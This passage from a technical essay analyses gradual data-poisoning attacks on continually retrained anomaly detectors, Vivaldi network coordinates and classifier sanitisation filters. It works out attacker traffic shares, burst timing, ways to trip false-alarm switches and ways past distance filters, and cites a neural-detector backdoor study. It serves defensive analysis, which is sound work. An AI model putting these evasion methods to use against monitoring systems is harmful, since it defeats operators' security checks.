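The connection is even closer for steady drift, because in the long run an attacker can move the detector as fast as it can follow real drift in normal data, whatever the value of *n*. Let *m* be the average age of the data that make up the centre, measured by the number of points received since each one arrived. It is about *n* for average-out and *n*/2 for a sliding window. If normal data move in one direction by *v* radii per point, the centre trails behind them by *vm* radii. The detector keeps accepting the data only while this lag is less than one radius, so it cannot follow drift faster than 1/*m* radii per point. An attacker who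 always sends a point on the boundary keeps the lag at exactly one radius, and so moves the centre at that same maximum speed. In practice the defender does slightly worse, because normal data are spread out and the detector starts rejecting some of them before the lag reaches a full radius.

A similar conflict arises in other continually trained models. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) analysed models that learn a sequence of tasks and are penalised for moving away from their previous state. They proved that if the attacker can shift the data in a constant fraction of the tasks, there are cases in which no choice of penalty guarantees that the model converges. The malicious shifts may be statistically indistinguishable from legitimate ones, so a penalty that suppresses the attack also suppresses learning.

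The choice of rule still affects how quickly an attacker makes early progress. The data in a sliding window of 2,000 points has the same average age as the data under average-out with *n* = 1,000, so both rules can follow the same steady drift, and an attacker eventually moves both centres at the same speed. However, moving the centre by the first 0.2 radii takes about 365 attack points with the window and only 200 with average-out, because average-out gives a new point a weight of 1/1,000 rather than 1/2,000. If the likely exploits lie close to the boundary, the sliding window is therefore the better choice, provided its length is twice average-out's *n*.

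How large a window can be before accuracy drops depends on the data. Bhatia and colleagues derive an upper limit on the size of MemStream's memory that is proportional to the spread of normal data divided by the speed of drift. On the network records used to compare replacement rules, accuracy peaked with a memory of 256 records and fell to an AUC of 0.811 with 1,024. But on a revised version of the same collection, with redundant and duplicate records removed, accuracy was highest (an AUC of 0.991) with the largest memory they tried, 16,384 records. An operator who picks a small window by default may help the attacker without gaining any accuracy.

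At the research institute in Kloft and Laskov's study, a window of 1,000 requests covers about 100 minutes of traffic. An attacker sending requests at the site's normal rate could get the farthest exploit accepted in about 16 minutes. With a one-week window, or about 100,000 requests, the same attack would take about 28 hours. But if the operator defines the window by the number of requests, an attacker who sends them at ten times the normal rate would need less than three hours.

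## What changes when honest data keep arriving?

The results so far assume that the attacker supplies every new point. Kloft and Laskov also calculated how far an attacker can shift the centre when they control only a fixed share ν of the incoming points and honest data keep pulling it back. If ν is below a critical value, the attack can be expected to fail however long it continues.

Their calculation is for exponential forgetting, which gives each new point a weight of 1/*n*. They assume at first that the detector accepts every honest point and that honest points average out at the original centre. From here on, *i* counts all arrivals, both honest and malicious.

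### Where push and pull balance

Suppose the centre has already moved *D* radii towards the target. An attack point lies one radius ahead of the centre and moves it forward by 1/*n* radii. An honest point lies on average *D* radii behind the centre and moves it back by *D*/*n*. Since a fraction ν of arrivals are attack points, the expected change per arrival is

[ν − (1 − ν)*D*]/*n*

The push is the same wherever the centre is, but the pull grows with *D*. They cancel at

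*D* = ν/(1 − ν)

The expected displacement climbs towards this ceiling. After *i* arrivals it has covered a fraction 1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/*n*)^*i* of the way, or roughly 1 − *e*^(−(1−ν)*i*/*n*). An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can expect to move the centre by at most 0.053 radii. The ceiling rises to 0.25 radii at 20% of the data and to one radius at 50%. Only an attacker who supplies all the data has no ceiling, and the displacement is then *i*/*n*, as before.

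To reach a target *D* radii outside the boundary, the attacker therefore needs to supply at least *D*/(1 + *D*) of the incoming points, which means at least *D* attack points for every honest one.

The attack fails if the target lies more than ν/(1 − ν) radii outside the boundary. The 2012 paper prints this condition the wrong way round, with the attack failing if the target is closer than that, but its results follow from the correct condition.

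The ceiling does not depend on *n*, but the time needed to approach it does. For a detector with *n* = 1,000 and a target 0.179 radii outside the boundary (the farthest of the 20 web exploits that Kloft and Laskov measured), the formula gives:

| Attacker's share | Ceiling (radii) | Arrivals needed | Attack points among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 179 | 179 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 395 | 197 |
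| 20% | 0.25 | 1,573 | 315 |
| 16% | 0.19 | 3,343 | 535 |
| 15% | 0.18 (0.176) | target out of reach | – |

Honest data only slightly increase the number of attack points needed until the attacker's share of the traffic falls close to the critical value. An attacker who controls half the traffic needs only 10% more attack points than one who controls all of it.

Here, an attacker who takes the best step every time also follows the best plan for the whole attack, because a centre that is farther forward now will, on average, be farther forward later. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) reports a similar result for a linear regression model whose incoming data an attacker alters. The attacked model settles into a steady state, and a greedy strategy comes close to the best possible one.

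### How firm is the ceiling?

The ceiling limits the average displacement. In any one attack, the centre varies around its expected position because honest and malicious points arrive in random order and the honest ones fall in random places. Kloft and Laskov also derived a limit on this variation. For ν = 0.05 and *n* = 1,000, the long-run standard deviation is at most about 0.024 radii, nearly half the ceiling. For *n* = 100,000, it is at most 0.0024 radii.

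In a two-dimensional simulation with ν = 0.05, *n* = 100,000 and 500,000 arrivals, the average of ten runs closely followed the predicted curve. With *n* this large, however, close agreement was almost certain. If a detector has a short memory, a patient attacker whose share of the data is slightly too small in theory still has a fair chance of succeeding by luck.

The ceiling also depends on the attacker's points being spread evenly over time. Kloft and Laskov model each arrival as an independent draw with probability ν of being malicious, but a real attacker can choose when to send. The research institute where they recorded their traffic received about 14,500 requests per day. An attacker who sent 180 requests, only 1.2% of the day's traffic, within a minute would push a detector with *n* = 1,000 far enough to accept the farthest exploit. Spread evenly over the day, the same 180 requests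 would move the centre by little more than 0.01 radii.

The important quantity is therefore the attacker's share of the data the detector currently retains. For a sliding window, the ceiling holds if attack points never exceed a fraction ν of the window, whatever their timing, and the honest points in it still average to the old centre. Increasing the window length *n* does not change the ceiling, but it makes luck less useful to the attacker and the fraction ν harder to exceed with a burst. With a window of 100,000 requests, a burst would need about 16,500 attack requests to reach the same exploit, more than the site normally receives in a day.

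### The never-discard rule has the same ceiling

Kloft and Laskov describe their result as a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound for the never-discard rule. The comparison is uneven because the exponential bound applies to an attacker who supplies all the data. When honest data also arrive, the never-discard rule has the same ceiling as the one in their result.

Suppose the centre has settled at a displacement of *D*. The attack points then lie at *D* + 1 and the honest points, on average, at 0. If attack points make up a fraction ν of the training set, its mean is ν(*D* + 1), and so

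*D* = ν(*D* + 1)

which again gives *D* = ν/(1 − ν). Nothing in this argument depends on how quickly the detector forgets. It works for any rule that treats honest and malicious points alike when it drops them or reduces their weight.

The rules do differ in how fast the centre approaches the ceiling. Under the never-discard rule, the *i*-th arrival has a weight of 1/(*n* + *i*), so on average it closes a fraction (1 − ν)/(*n* + *i*) of the remaining gap. Multiplying these steps together shows that after *i* arrivals the centre has covered about

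1 − (1 + *i*/*n*)^(−(1−ν))

of the distance. With a sliding window, the displacement over the first *n* arrivals is about *e*^(ν*i*/*n*) − 1, by the same reasoning as when the attacker supplies everything. For *n* = 1,000 and ν = 0.05, the expected displacements are:

| Arrivals | Never-discard | Exponential forgetting | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.032 | 0.051 |
| 10,000 | 0.047 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
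| 100,000 | 0.052 | 0.053 | 0.053 |

The honest data therefore set the ceiling, and discarding old data only changes how soon the attacker gets near it. Letting old data expire does no harm in the long run if the attacker's target lies beyond the ceiling, but when the target is within reach, keeping all the data delays the attacker.

These results measure displacement from the centre of the honest data. If the honest data drift towards the attacker's target, the furthest point the attacker can reach moves with them, and the attacker needs a smaller share of the data.

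### Recovery after the attack

The removal rules matter more once the attack stops. With a sliding window, every attack point is gone after *n* honest arrivals. Under exponential forgetting, a fraction *e*^(−*i*/*n*) of the displacement remains after *i* honest arrivals, so it shrinks but never reaches zero. If the detector never discards data and held *m* points when the attack ended, the remaining fraction is *m*/(*m* + *i*).

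| Rule | Half the displacement gone after | Nine tenths gone after |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.5*n* | 0.9*n* |
| Exponential forgetting | 0.69*n* | 2.3*n* |
| Never-discard | *m* | 9*m* |

(The figures for the sliding window are for an attack that had already settled at its ceiling, so that attack points were spread evenly through the window.)

If ten honest requests arrive each minute, a sliding window of 1,000 no longer contains any poisoned points after 100 minutes, while exponential forgetting with the same *n* takes nearly four hours to remove 90% of the displacement.

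The detector starts rejecting the target again before it has fully recovered. Suppose an attacker with 20% of the traffic has pushed a detector with *n* = 1,000 to the ceiling of 0.25 radii, and then stops. The farthest exploit, which requires a displacement of 0.179 radii, is rejected again after about 284 honest arrivals with a sliding window and 334 with exponential forgetting, or roughly half an hour either way. An attacker who wants lasting access must therefore keep sending poison, but the speed of recovery makes no difference to one who needs to get only a single exploit packet through.

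These recovery times, like the ceiling, apply only if the detector still accepts honest points.

### When the detector rejects honest points

The detector can begin rejecting honest points while the attack is still going on. As the centre moves, the first honest points to fall outside the boundary are those on the far side, which were pulling the centre back hardest. Kloft and Laskov note that the centre speeds up once this happens.

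For an attacker who supplies 30% of the incoming data, the ceiling on the centre's movement is 0.43 radii. If the detector starts rejecting half of the honest points, attack points make up 46% of what it accepts, and the ceiling doubles to 0.86. The true ceiling is even higher, because the honest points that remain tend to lie on the attacker's side. A higher ceiling lets the centre move farther, which makes the detector reject more honest data and raises the ceiling again. This cycle can repeat, moving the centre farther each time.

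The moving boundary causes this. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, analyse the same update rule against an attacker who supplies a fixed fraction of the data and watches the model throughout, but who must place every point inside a fixed ball around the true mean. If that ball has radius *r*, an attack point in the arithmetic above lies at most 1 radius from the original centre instead of *D* + 1, so the centre settles at *D* = ν. Even with no honest data, the attacker can move the centre only one radius.

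Bose and colleagues obtain a guarantee that covers random variation as well as the average. They give every possible position of the estimate a score, then look for the position and attack point with the largest sum of current error and expected change in score. Over many updates the changes in score cancel out, so the average error cannot exceed that largest sum, whatever the attacker does. For estimating a mean, a computer can find a good scoring function efficiently. Bose and colleagues also add random noise to each update, tuning its shape on similar data, and report much lower errors in a test with 20 dimensions. It is not obvious why this works for a mean, because noise that averages zero does not change the expected displacement.

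A fixed ball suits only data that don't change over time, but most operators retrain because their data do change. Kloft and Laskov let the boundary keep moving and add a safeguard.

### The false-alarm switch

The safeguard monitors the false-alarm rate, which is the rate at which the detector rejects honest points. The operator chooses a maximum rate, α. If the rate rises above α, the detector returns to a saved safe state, and in Kloft and Laskov's preprint it also stops updating for a while.

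The switch limits both of the effects that made the ceiling rise. At most a fraction α of honest points fail to pull the centre back, and the honest points that remain can lean towards the target by at most α radii on average. Putting these limits into the balance between push and pull gives

*D* ≤ (*C* + α)/(1 − α), where *C* = ν/(1 − ν)

This is a slightly simpler form of the bound that Kloft and Laskov prove. For ν = 0.05 and α = 0.005, the bound is 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 if the detector accepts all honest data. With α = 0.05 it is 0.108, so a generous threshold roughly doubles what the attacker might achieve.

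The switch stops the attacker from exceeding the original ceiling by driving honest data out of the training set, but it does not lower that ceiling. The proof also assumes that honest data are symmetric about the original centre along the attack direction, since otherwise the resets could help the attacker. Real data may not meet this condition.

The defender also has to measure the false-alarm rate. Kloft and Laskov suggest caching incoming data, perhaps for 24 hours, and training on them only once there are enough to estimate the rate with confidence. At the research institute, a detector that rejects 0.1% of normal requests would raise about 15 false alarms a day, and one that rejects 0.5% would raise about 73, so the two rates are easy to tell apart after a day.

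A cache also slows the attack. Suppose the detector tests a whole day's requests against the old boundary, then replaces its entire training set with those it accepts. On the first day, the attacker can place points only one radius from the original centre, which moves the centre by ν radii. The centre reaches ν + ν² on the second day, ν + ν² + ν³ on the third, and so on. The sum approaches ν/(1 − ν), so the ceiling is unchanged. If the attacker sends 16% of the traffic, the farthest exploit becomes acceptable on the second day, whereas without a cache it would take about five and a half hours at ten requests a minute. But the detector is then up to a day behind real changes in traffic.

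### Critical shares for real exploits

Kloft and Laskov calculated the share an attacker would need in practice by applying *D*/(1 + *D*) to the distances they had measured for the 20 exploits. The critical shares ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. Fifteen exploits needed at least 13%, and the other five needed less than 10%.

These are calculated figures. Kloft and Laskov simulated the attack itself for two of the exploits, the farthest and the nearest, both against exponential forgetting:

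| Exploit | Distance outside boundary | Calculated critical share | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV (a Microsoft web server) | 0.179 | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |
| ALT-N WebAdmin (an administration tool) | 0.058 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |

The agreement is good. Setting the switch at 0.5% in the bound gives slightly lower thresholds of 14.8% and 5.0%, and both failed attacks are below those too. But the honest traffic in the simulations was drawn at random from a pool of 500 recorded requests, so it had no drift or daily rhythm, and the attacker sent no bursts. The results therefore confirm the arithmetic only under the conditions it assumes.

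Kloft and Laskov chose the 0.5% threshold by running attacks for 10,000 arrivals, with various shares of attack data, and recording the highest false-alarm rate in ten runs. They reasoned that a lower threshold could stop updates almost permanently, while a higher one could let an attack through unnoticed. They estimated the rate on 500 held-out requests, so 0.5% is a rough figure, equal to two and a half requests.

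The switch apparently did nothing to stop the attacker with 16% of the traffic, probably because most honest points in a space with hundreds of dimensions lie almost at right angles to the direction of the attack. If an honest request is 0.9 radii from the old centre, and the centre moves 0.18 radii at right angles to it, the new distance is only 0.92, so the request stays comfortably inside the boundary while the exploit gets in. The false-alarm rate is therefore a poor measure of how far a small, well-aimed attack has progressed, though it should still reveal a runaway.

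*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) makes a stronger case for monitoring. It argues that an attacker who greedily lowers a classifier's accuracy at every update causes a gradual decline, which a simple monitor can detect in time for someone to intervene. But that attacker wants to do general damage, and an attacker who wants one exploit accepted doesn't need to reduce accuracy on anything else.

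The critical shares also don't carry over to other kinds of model. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted backdoors, which are hidden responses to a particular trigger pattern, in neural detectors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data. The poisoned models performed almost normally on clean inputs. A single accepted point can contribute at most 1/*n* of the influence on a mean, but a neural network can learn a special response to a rare pattern without changing much elsewhere, so a small share of poisoned data doesn't guarantee a small effect.

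### How expensive is a share of the traffic?

Kloft and Laskov argue that a share of 5 to 20% could be a serious obstacle on highly visible sites, because generating that much traffic would probably cost too much. They give no prices, but the requirement of *D* attack points per honest point gives the volume, which is tiny on a quiet site. At the research institute, an attacker would need about 2,600 requests a day for the farthest exploit and 840 for the nearest. Any laptop can send that many, since even the higher figure is fewer than two a minute. On a site with 10,000 honest requests a second, the farthest exploit would take 1,790 a second. The attacker would probably need many machines, and the traffic would risk looking like a denial-of-service attack.

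Even a busy site gets less honest traffic at certain hours. If honest traffic falls to a tenth at night, an attacker who sends one request for every ten honest ones during the day, and keeps sending at the same rate, goes from 9% of all requests to 50%. A window of several days smooths this out, but a window of 100 minutes can contain only night traffic.

*PACOL* (2023) cites research showing that an attacker could poison web-scale datasets for less than $60. Those datasets are used to train large models, and that price does not apply to maintaining a steady share of one site's traffic.

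Kloft and Laskov call a limit on the attacker's share passive and consider it not enough by itself, because the operator does not control how much honest traffic arrives. The operator can cap how many training points come from any one address, but an attacker with many addresses can get around the cap.

### Tripping the switch on purpose

An attacker may also want to trip the switch, which is easy if the operator counts every flagged request as a false alarm. At the research institute, a threshold of 0.5% allows about 73 flagged requests a day and normal traffic already produces 15, so 58 junk requests would be enough. These requests do not have to enter the training set or fall near the boundary. Ordinary automated scanning, which public web servers receive constantly, might trip the switch by accident.

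Researchers have turned a different defence against its users in this way. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) proposes a method that looks for inputs that a poisoning attack seems to target, then repairs the model's behaviour on them. The paper also tests an attacker who deliberately triggers the repair so that it changes a correct prediction into a wrong one. The method wrongly identified an input as a target between 5 and 20% of the time, depending on the attack pattern, and an attacker could keep trying until it made this mistake.

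Tripping the false-alarm switch does less immediate harm, because the detector returns to a clean model that still flags the exploit. But each reset discards what the detector has learned from honest data since the operator saved that model. An attacker who trips the switch every day keeps the detector frozen at the saved model, so its false alarms increase as traffic drifts. Those alarms then trip the switch without the attacker's help, and the operator may eventually raise the threshold or turn the switch off. The damage can be greater if other systems respond to alarms automatically. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) mentions the wiping of important data as a possible unwanted response to false alarms.

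The operator can make the switch immune to junk by measuring false alarms only on a stored set of requests known to be normal, because an attacker who can only send new data cannot add to that set. But as traffic changes, a detector that correctly follows the change will start to reject the old requests, so someone has to keep replacing them with equally trustworthy new ones.

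## Can a filter catch points that are each only slightly wrong?

The false-alarm switch reacts only once the detector has begun to reject legitimate data. Sanitisation is meant to act earlier. A common filter measures each new point's distance from what currently counts as normal and removes the point if that distance is too large.

The self-admission rule already filters suspicious points, but gradual poisoning gets past it by moving the centre from which it measures distance. Any filter that learns its reference point from the same data stream has this weakness.

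### A stricter filter around the same centre

An operator might filter training data more strictly than traffic. Suppose the detector still accepts traffic within one radius of the centre but trains only on points within *s* radii, where *s* is less than 1. Each attack point then moves the centre *s*/*n* radii under exponential forgetting. If *s* is a half, an attacker who supplies all the data needs twice as many points to move the centre a given distance, but can still move it as far as they like.

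When honest data keep arriving, the stricter filter also removes some of those. Let *q* be the fraction of honest points it removes, and suppose the rest still average out at the original centre. The push and pull then balance at

*D* = [*s*/(1 − *q*)] × ν/(1 − ν)

The ceiling falls only if *s* is smaller than 1 − *q*. A filter set at 80% of the radius leaves the ceiling unchanged if it removes 20% of the honest points, and raises it if it removes more. That can easily happen in a high-dimensional space, where honest points tend to lie at similar distances from the centre, so a slightly smaller radius can exclude most of them.

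### Computers that estimate delays from reported positions

Some of the clearest experiments on distance filters come from network coordinate systems, which estimate the delay between any two computers in a large network without measuring every pair. Each computer has a position in an imaginary space, and the distance between two positions is the estimated round-trip time in milliseconds. File-sharing programs can use these estimates to find nearby computers to download from.

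In Vivaldi, a widely used design, each computer regularly contacts a peer. The peer reports its position, and the computer measures the delay between them. If the two positions are too far apart for that delay, the computer moves its own position towards the peer's, and if they are too close together, it moves away. The positions settle as if springs joined the computers. Vivaldi has no way to check the position a peer reports, so a peer can lie about it.

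Zage and Nita-Rotaru proposed two filters for this problem in 2007. The spatial filter compares three quantities with the values that all peers produced in recent rounds: the error a peer reports for its own position, how far that position has moved since the last report, and the delay to the peer. The temporal filter compares five similar quantities, including the computer's own recent movement, with everything the computer has accepted since it joined.

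Both filters use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each quantity normally varies, so the accepted region is an ellipsoid instead of a ball. A computer ignores any report that fails either filter and leaves it out of the history used to judge later reports. In effect, the spatial filter uses a sliding window, the temporal filter keeps its whole history, and both follow the self-admission rule.

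### Small, consistent lies

In *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (2009), Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues attacked these filters on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research computers. Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues published a longer version with further experiments in 2011. They ran a Vivaldi-based system on about 400 computers and gave the spatial filter a history of 64 rounds. They tuned both filters to give accurate positions with few false rejections. The attackers joined after two hours, when the positions had settled.

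An attacker first told the victim a position close to the victim's own, then shifted it 2 milliseconds towards a remote target with each later report. Chan-Tin and colleagues measured the damage by the median relative error, the gap between the estimated and actual delay as a fraction of the actual delay. For comparison, they also ran a crude attack with random positions on the same system without filters.

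| Attack | Filters | Attackers | Minutes since start | Median relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | on | 0% | 500 | 0.12 |
| Random positions | off | 11% | 500 | 0.23 |
| Small steps | on | 11% | 500 | 0.25 |
| Small steps | on | 5% | 1,000 | above 0.5 |

The careful attack on the protected system therefore did as much damage after 500 minutes as the crude attack on the unprotected one. The error from the careful attack also kept growing, whereas the error from the crude attack stayed at around 0.2. These figures don't show how much the filters slowed the careful attack, because the unprotected system faced only the crude one.

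The filters limited the size of the steps attackers could use. With 11% attackers, steps of 5 or 10 milliseconds raised the error after two hours instead of four. Attacks with steps of 50 or 100 milliseconds worked less well, and those with steps of 250 failed. But an attacker who stayed below the limit could still make the system useless within a day.

Attackers could also use small steps for more specific purposes. Attackers who controlled 6% of the computers pushed two groups of honest computers in opposite directions until the network split into two clusters. In another experiment, attackers controlled 11% of the computers, and one of these appeared to be the victim's nearest neighbour 41% of the time. In a file-sharing network, the victim would then contact that computer first.

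Just 5% of the computers could do so much because Zage and Nita-Rotaru's filters check how far a peer has moved since its last report, but not how far away it has ended up. An attacker can therefore move far away in small steps, and its pull on the victim grows with the distance. When every attack point must lie within one radius of the current centre, an attacker with 5% of the data can move a centroid detector by only 0.053 radii.

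If the honest peers don't move, the victim settles at very roughly ν times the attacker's reported distance. The target in these experiments was 4,000 milliseconds from the origin, excluding an extra height coordinate. Even 5% of that is 200 milliseconds, a large error for an internet delay.

### Did the reference move?

Chan-Tin and colleagues blame the filters' use of recent history. Because network conditions vary, a filter has to base its accepted range on recent reports, and an attacker who influences those reports can gradually widen the range. This is a real weakness, but their attack may not have needed to exploit it. If a step of 2 milliseconds is small enough to pass the first time, it will probably pass the thousandth time too, even if the filter's definition of a normal step never changes.

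A test of another filter supports this reading. Kaafar and colleagues, also in 2007, proposed making some of the computers trusted machines that exchange positions only with each other. The trusted machines use these exchanges to estimate how errors normally change over time, and send the resulting settings to the other computers. Each of those computers uses the settings in a Kalman filter, a standard method for predicting a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The filter predicts the error of the next update from the computer's own past errors, and the computer rejects the update if the measured error is too far from the prediction.

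The attacker cannot influence the trusted machines. In 2009 Chan-Tin and colleagues nevertheless expected this filter to fail, and in the longer version of their paper they tested it in simulations where 8% of the computers were trusted. When 20% of the computers were attackers taking steps of 10 milliseconds, the network again split into two groups. By the end, a computer was on average 2.2 times as far from the centre of the other group as from the centre of its own. The filter flagged very few of the malicious updates.

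The trusted settings determined how far a measurement could differ from each computer's prediction and still be accepted, but they did not determine the computer's correct position. Its predictions still depended on its own past errors, which the attackers could affect. The damage is harder to judge than in the PlanetLab experiments because the median relative error hardly changed. Chan-Tin and colleagues count the split between the groups as a success for the attack, and it would matter to an application that relied on distances between them.

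### Checking reports against fixed laws

Nita-Rotaru later helped develop a different defence. In *Securing Virtual Coordinates by Enforcing Physical Laws* (2012), Seibert, Becker and colleagues present Newton, a version of Vivaldi that checks reports against the laws of motion. Vivaldi imitates a system of springs, so honest computers should move as objects joined by springs would. Newton ignores any report that fails one or more of its three checks.

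The first check uses the average position of all the computers in the network. Springs alone cannot move this average, because all computers start at the origin and a spring pulls equally hard on both ends. Each computer estimates the average from its own position and those of its randomly chosen neighbours. If the estimate is more than 20 milliseconds from the origin, the computer ignores the neighbour that has pushed it furthest in that direction.

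The second check compares neighbours that are physically close to each other. Similar forces should act on them, so a computer can use the forces on itself to predict where a close neighbour should have moved. It ignores the neighbour if the reported position is more than 35 milliseconds from the prediction. In tests on PlanetLab, this threshold caught 84% of malicious updates and wrongly rejected 11% of honest ones.

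The third check is based on the idea that forces should shrink as the springs settle. Real internet delays change too much for a computer to apply this rule directly, so Newton instead rejects any force much larger than the median force from the computer's neighbours.

Some attacks that get past one check can be caught by another. A computer has 32 randomly chosen neighbours, so if only one neighbour lies, that neighbour can report a position about 660 milliseconds from its true one before the average of all 33 positions moves by 20 milliseconds. But the lying neighbour would then exert an unusually large force, which the third check should catch. Attackers who push groups of computers in opposite directions leave the average unchanged, so only the other two checks can detect them.

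Seibert and colleagues simulated 1,740 computers using delays measured on the real internet. When 10% of the computers carried out a frog-boiling attack, the average position moved far from the origin in plain Vivaldi. It moved less with Zage and Nita-Rotaru's filters, but still ended up near (100, 100). With Newton it stopped at about (13, 15), almost exactly 20 milliseconds from the origin, because at that point the computers identified and ignored the attackers.

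When up to 30% of the computers were malicious, Newton's estimates stayed about as accurate as Vivaldi's were without an attack. They lost little accuracy at 50%, but got worse at 60 and 70%. Frog-boiling had no effect on Newton in tests with 500 PlanetLab computers. Those tests lasted only 30 minutes, but each computer contacted a peer every second, so they contained as many updates as five hours of Chan-Tin and colleagues' experiments.

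Seibert and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the thresholds. When 30% of the computers sent false values just within one check's threshold, the error didn't increase significantly. Attackers who circled slowly around the origin, which leaves the average unchanged, reduced accuracy only slightly. Each threshold test exploited only one of the three checks, so an attacker who exploited all three at once might do better.

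Newton's reference is also not completely fixed. The median force comes from a computer's neighbours, so attackers can control it once they make up most of those neighbours. Seibert and colleagues estimate that when 70% of the network is malicious, about 54% of a computer's neighbours are malicious, which helps explain why accuracy fell at that point.

Legitimate change does not disturb the first check, because the average position stays at the origin even as delays rise and fall. This property would be valuable in any detector. Over four days on PlanetLab, 12% of the routes between computers changed substantially, and Newton's error still fell to 3 milliseconds.

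Few operators of anomaly detectors have a reference like this. No physical law determines what the average web request looks like, and a filter that used last year's average as its reference would reject this year's traffic. Industrial plants may be an exception, because water that enters a tank must either leave it or raise its level.

### Clean and poisoned references

Studies of classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort data into classes, give the most direct comparisons of how much an operator gains from a reference that the attacker cannot move. The attacker in these studies wants to increase the overall error rate and usually adds all the poison at once. The error rates therefore don't carry over to an anomaly detector whose attacker has a single target, but the comparison between clean and poisoned references is still useful.

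In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Steinhardt, Koh and Liang combined two distance filters. The sphere filter removes an example that is too far from the mean of its class. The slab filter measures distance only along the line joining the two class means, the direction in which the classes differ. One version of the filters used the true means, which a real operator would not know exactly, and the other used means estimated from the poisoned data.

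| Data | Poison added, relative to honest data | Filter's reference | Error before attack | Error after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 30% | clean | 1% | at most 4% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 30% | poisoned | 1% | 40% |
| Photos of dogs and fish | 30% | clean | 1% | at most 4% |
| Photos of dogs and fish | 30% | poisoned | 1% | 22% |
| IMDB film reviews | 3% | clean | 12% | 23% |

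For the handwritten digits, Steinhardt and colleagues also calculated that no attack could cause more than about 7% error against the clean filters. Estimating the means from poisoned data therefore allowed an attack that the clean filters would have prevented.

The attacker puts nearly all the poison in one place, which shifts the mean of a class and so rotates the line along which the slab filter measures points. The poison looks ordinary along the new line, although it is far outside the region the filter would have accepted before.

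This takes a lot of poison. When the attacker added no more than 5%, even the filters with poisoned means kept the error low on both sets of images.

A clean reference may not be enough. On the film reviews, 3% poison nearly doubled the error even though the attacker had no influence on the filter. Steinhardt and colleagues represented each review by which of 89,527 words it contained, and most of those words have little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. Such words enlarge the region the filter accepts without moving the two classes further apart, which leaves an attacker plenty of room for examples that pass the filter but still mislead the classifier.

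### How much does the moving reference matter?

The same three researchers, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), later tested five filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. All five learned from poisoned data. Two were the sphere and slab filters. Of the other three, one removed examples far from their nearest neighbours, one removed examples that a preliminary model fitted badly, and one removed examples that did not follow the main patterns of variation in the data.

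Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class. The attacker added only 3% poison, so a perfect filter could have removed all of it. But the error rose from 3% to 24% on a collection of emails for training spam filters, and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews. The attacks got past all five filters with a single set of poisoned examples, although Koh and colleagues tested each filter separately.

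An attacker can get past the nearest-neighbour filter by placing the poisoned examples close together, so that each has several near neighbours. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common kinds of classifier, this doesn't weaken the attack if the accepted regions are fixed and convex (without dents or holes). Any result achievable with many different poisoned examples is also achievable with copies of just two, one in each class. The attacker can add a little random noise to the copies so that an operator can't remove them as exact duplicates.

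Older attacks did badly in these experiments because they were not designed to avoid filters. A filter can therefore be useful against a careless attacker, but testing it only against these older attacks would make it look much safer than it is.

Koh and colleagues also measured how much of the damage came from moving the filter's reference. They compared an attacker who repeatedly adjusted the poison as the filter changed with one who planned the whole attack against the filter that clean data would produce. With 3% poison in the emails, the adjustments added only a few percentage points to the error. With 30% poison in the handwritten digits, the error rose by 7.5 percentage points with the adjustments and 1.1 without them.

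This agrees with the arithmetic of the centroid detector. An attacker who adds 3% as many points as there are honest ones can move the centre by at most 0.03 radii, compared with 0.3 radii for one who adds 30%. When the attacker's share is small, the reference barely moves, and the damage comes from poisoned points inside a nearly unchanged region.

The same arithmetic suggests that a clean reference would help little against the exploits Kloft and Laskov measured. If a filter admits training points only within one radius of the *original* centre, the ceiling is ν radii instead of ν/(1 − ν), as with the fixed ball Bose and colleagues analysed. The share needed then rises only from 15.2% to 17.9% for the farthest exploit and from 5.5% to 5.8% for the nearest.

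A clean reference matters much more when the attacker's target is distant. An attacker who supplies half the data can move an ordinary centroid detector by one radius, but only by half a radius if the detector uses the fixed filter.

### When can a clean reference stop an attack?

In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019), Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri worked out conditions under which a filter stops an attack completely. Their classifier updates after every example, which makes it closer to a continually retrained detector. The operator builds the filter from clean data before the attack and leaves it unchanged.

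The classifier is a list of weights θ. An example consists of a list of numbers *x* and a label *y*, which is +1 or −1. After each accepted example, the new weights are

θ + η*yx*/(1 + *e*^(*y*θ·*x*))

where η sets the size of the updates. The fraction affects only how far the weights move. The direction is always that of *x*, or its opposite if the label is −1. An attacker who wants to turn θ into some target θ* therefore needs examples that pass the filter and push in the direction from θ to θ*.

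If the filter accepts such examples down to arbitrarily small sizes, the attack is fast, because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision the attacker wants. Getting ten times closer to θ* always takes about the same number of extra examples. If every acceptable example pushes away from the target, the attack fails no matter how many are used. Between these extremes, the result depends on the details.

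For a filter based on distance from the class means, the fast attack works if the threshold is larger than the distance from zero to the nearer mean, because the filter then accepts small examples of that class pointing in every direction. A strict enough threshold can make the attack impossible but may reject many honest examples.

Filters that limit only the overall size of an example are always weak by this standard. Wang and colleagues think the slab filter may be very effective, which seems to contradict Steinhardt and colleagues' experience with the handwritten digits. But Wang and colleagues computed the means for their filter from clean data, so the attacker could not rotate the filter.

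Wang and colleagues also found that defences work better when the classes are well separated and the data have few dimensions, which is consistent with the contrast between the digits and the film reviews. Similarly, if harmful points lie far from normal ones in the features an anomaly detector uses, an operator can set a strict threshold without losing much legitimate data.

### Filters that remove the wrong points

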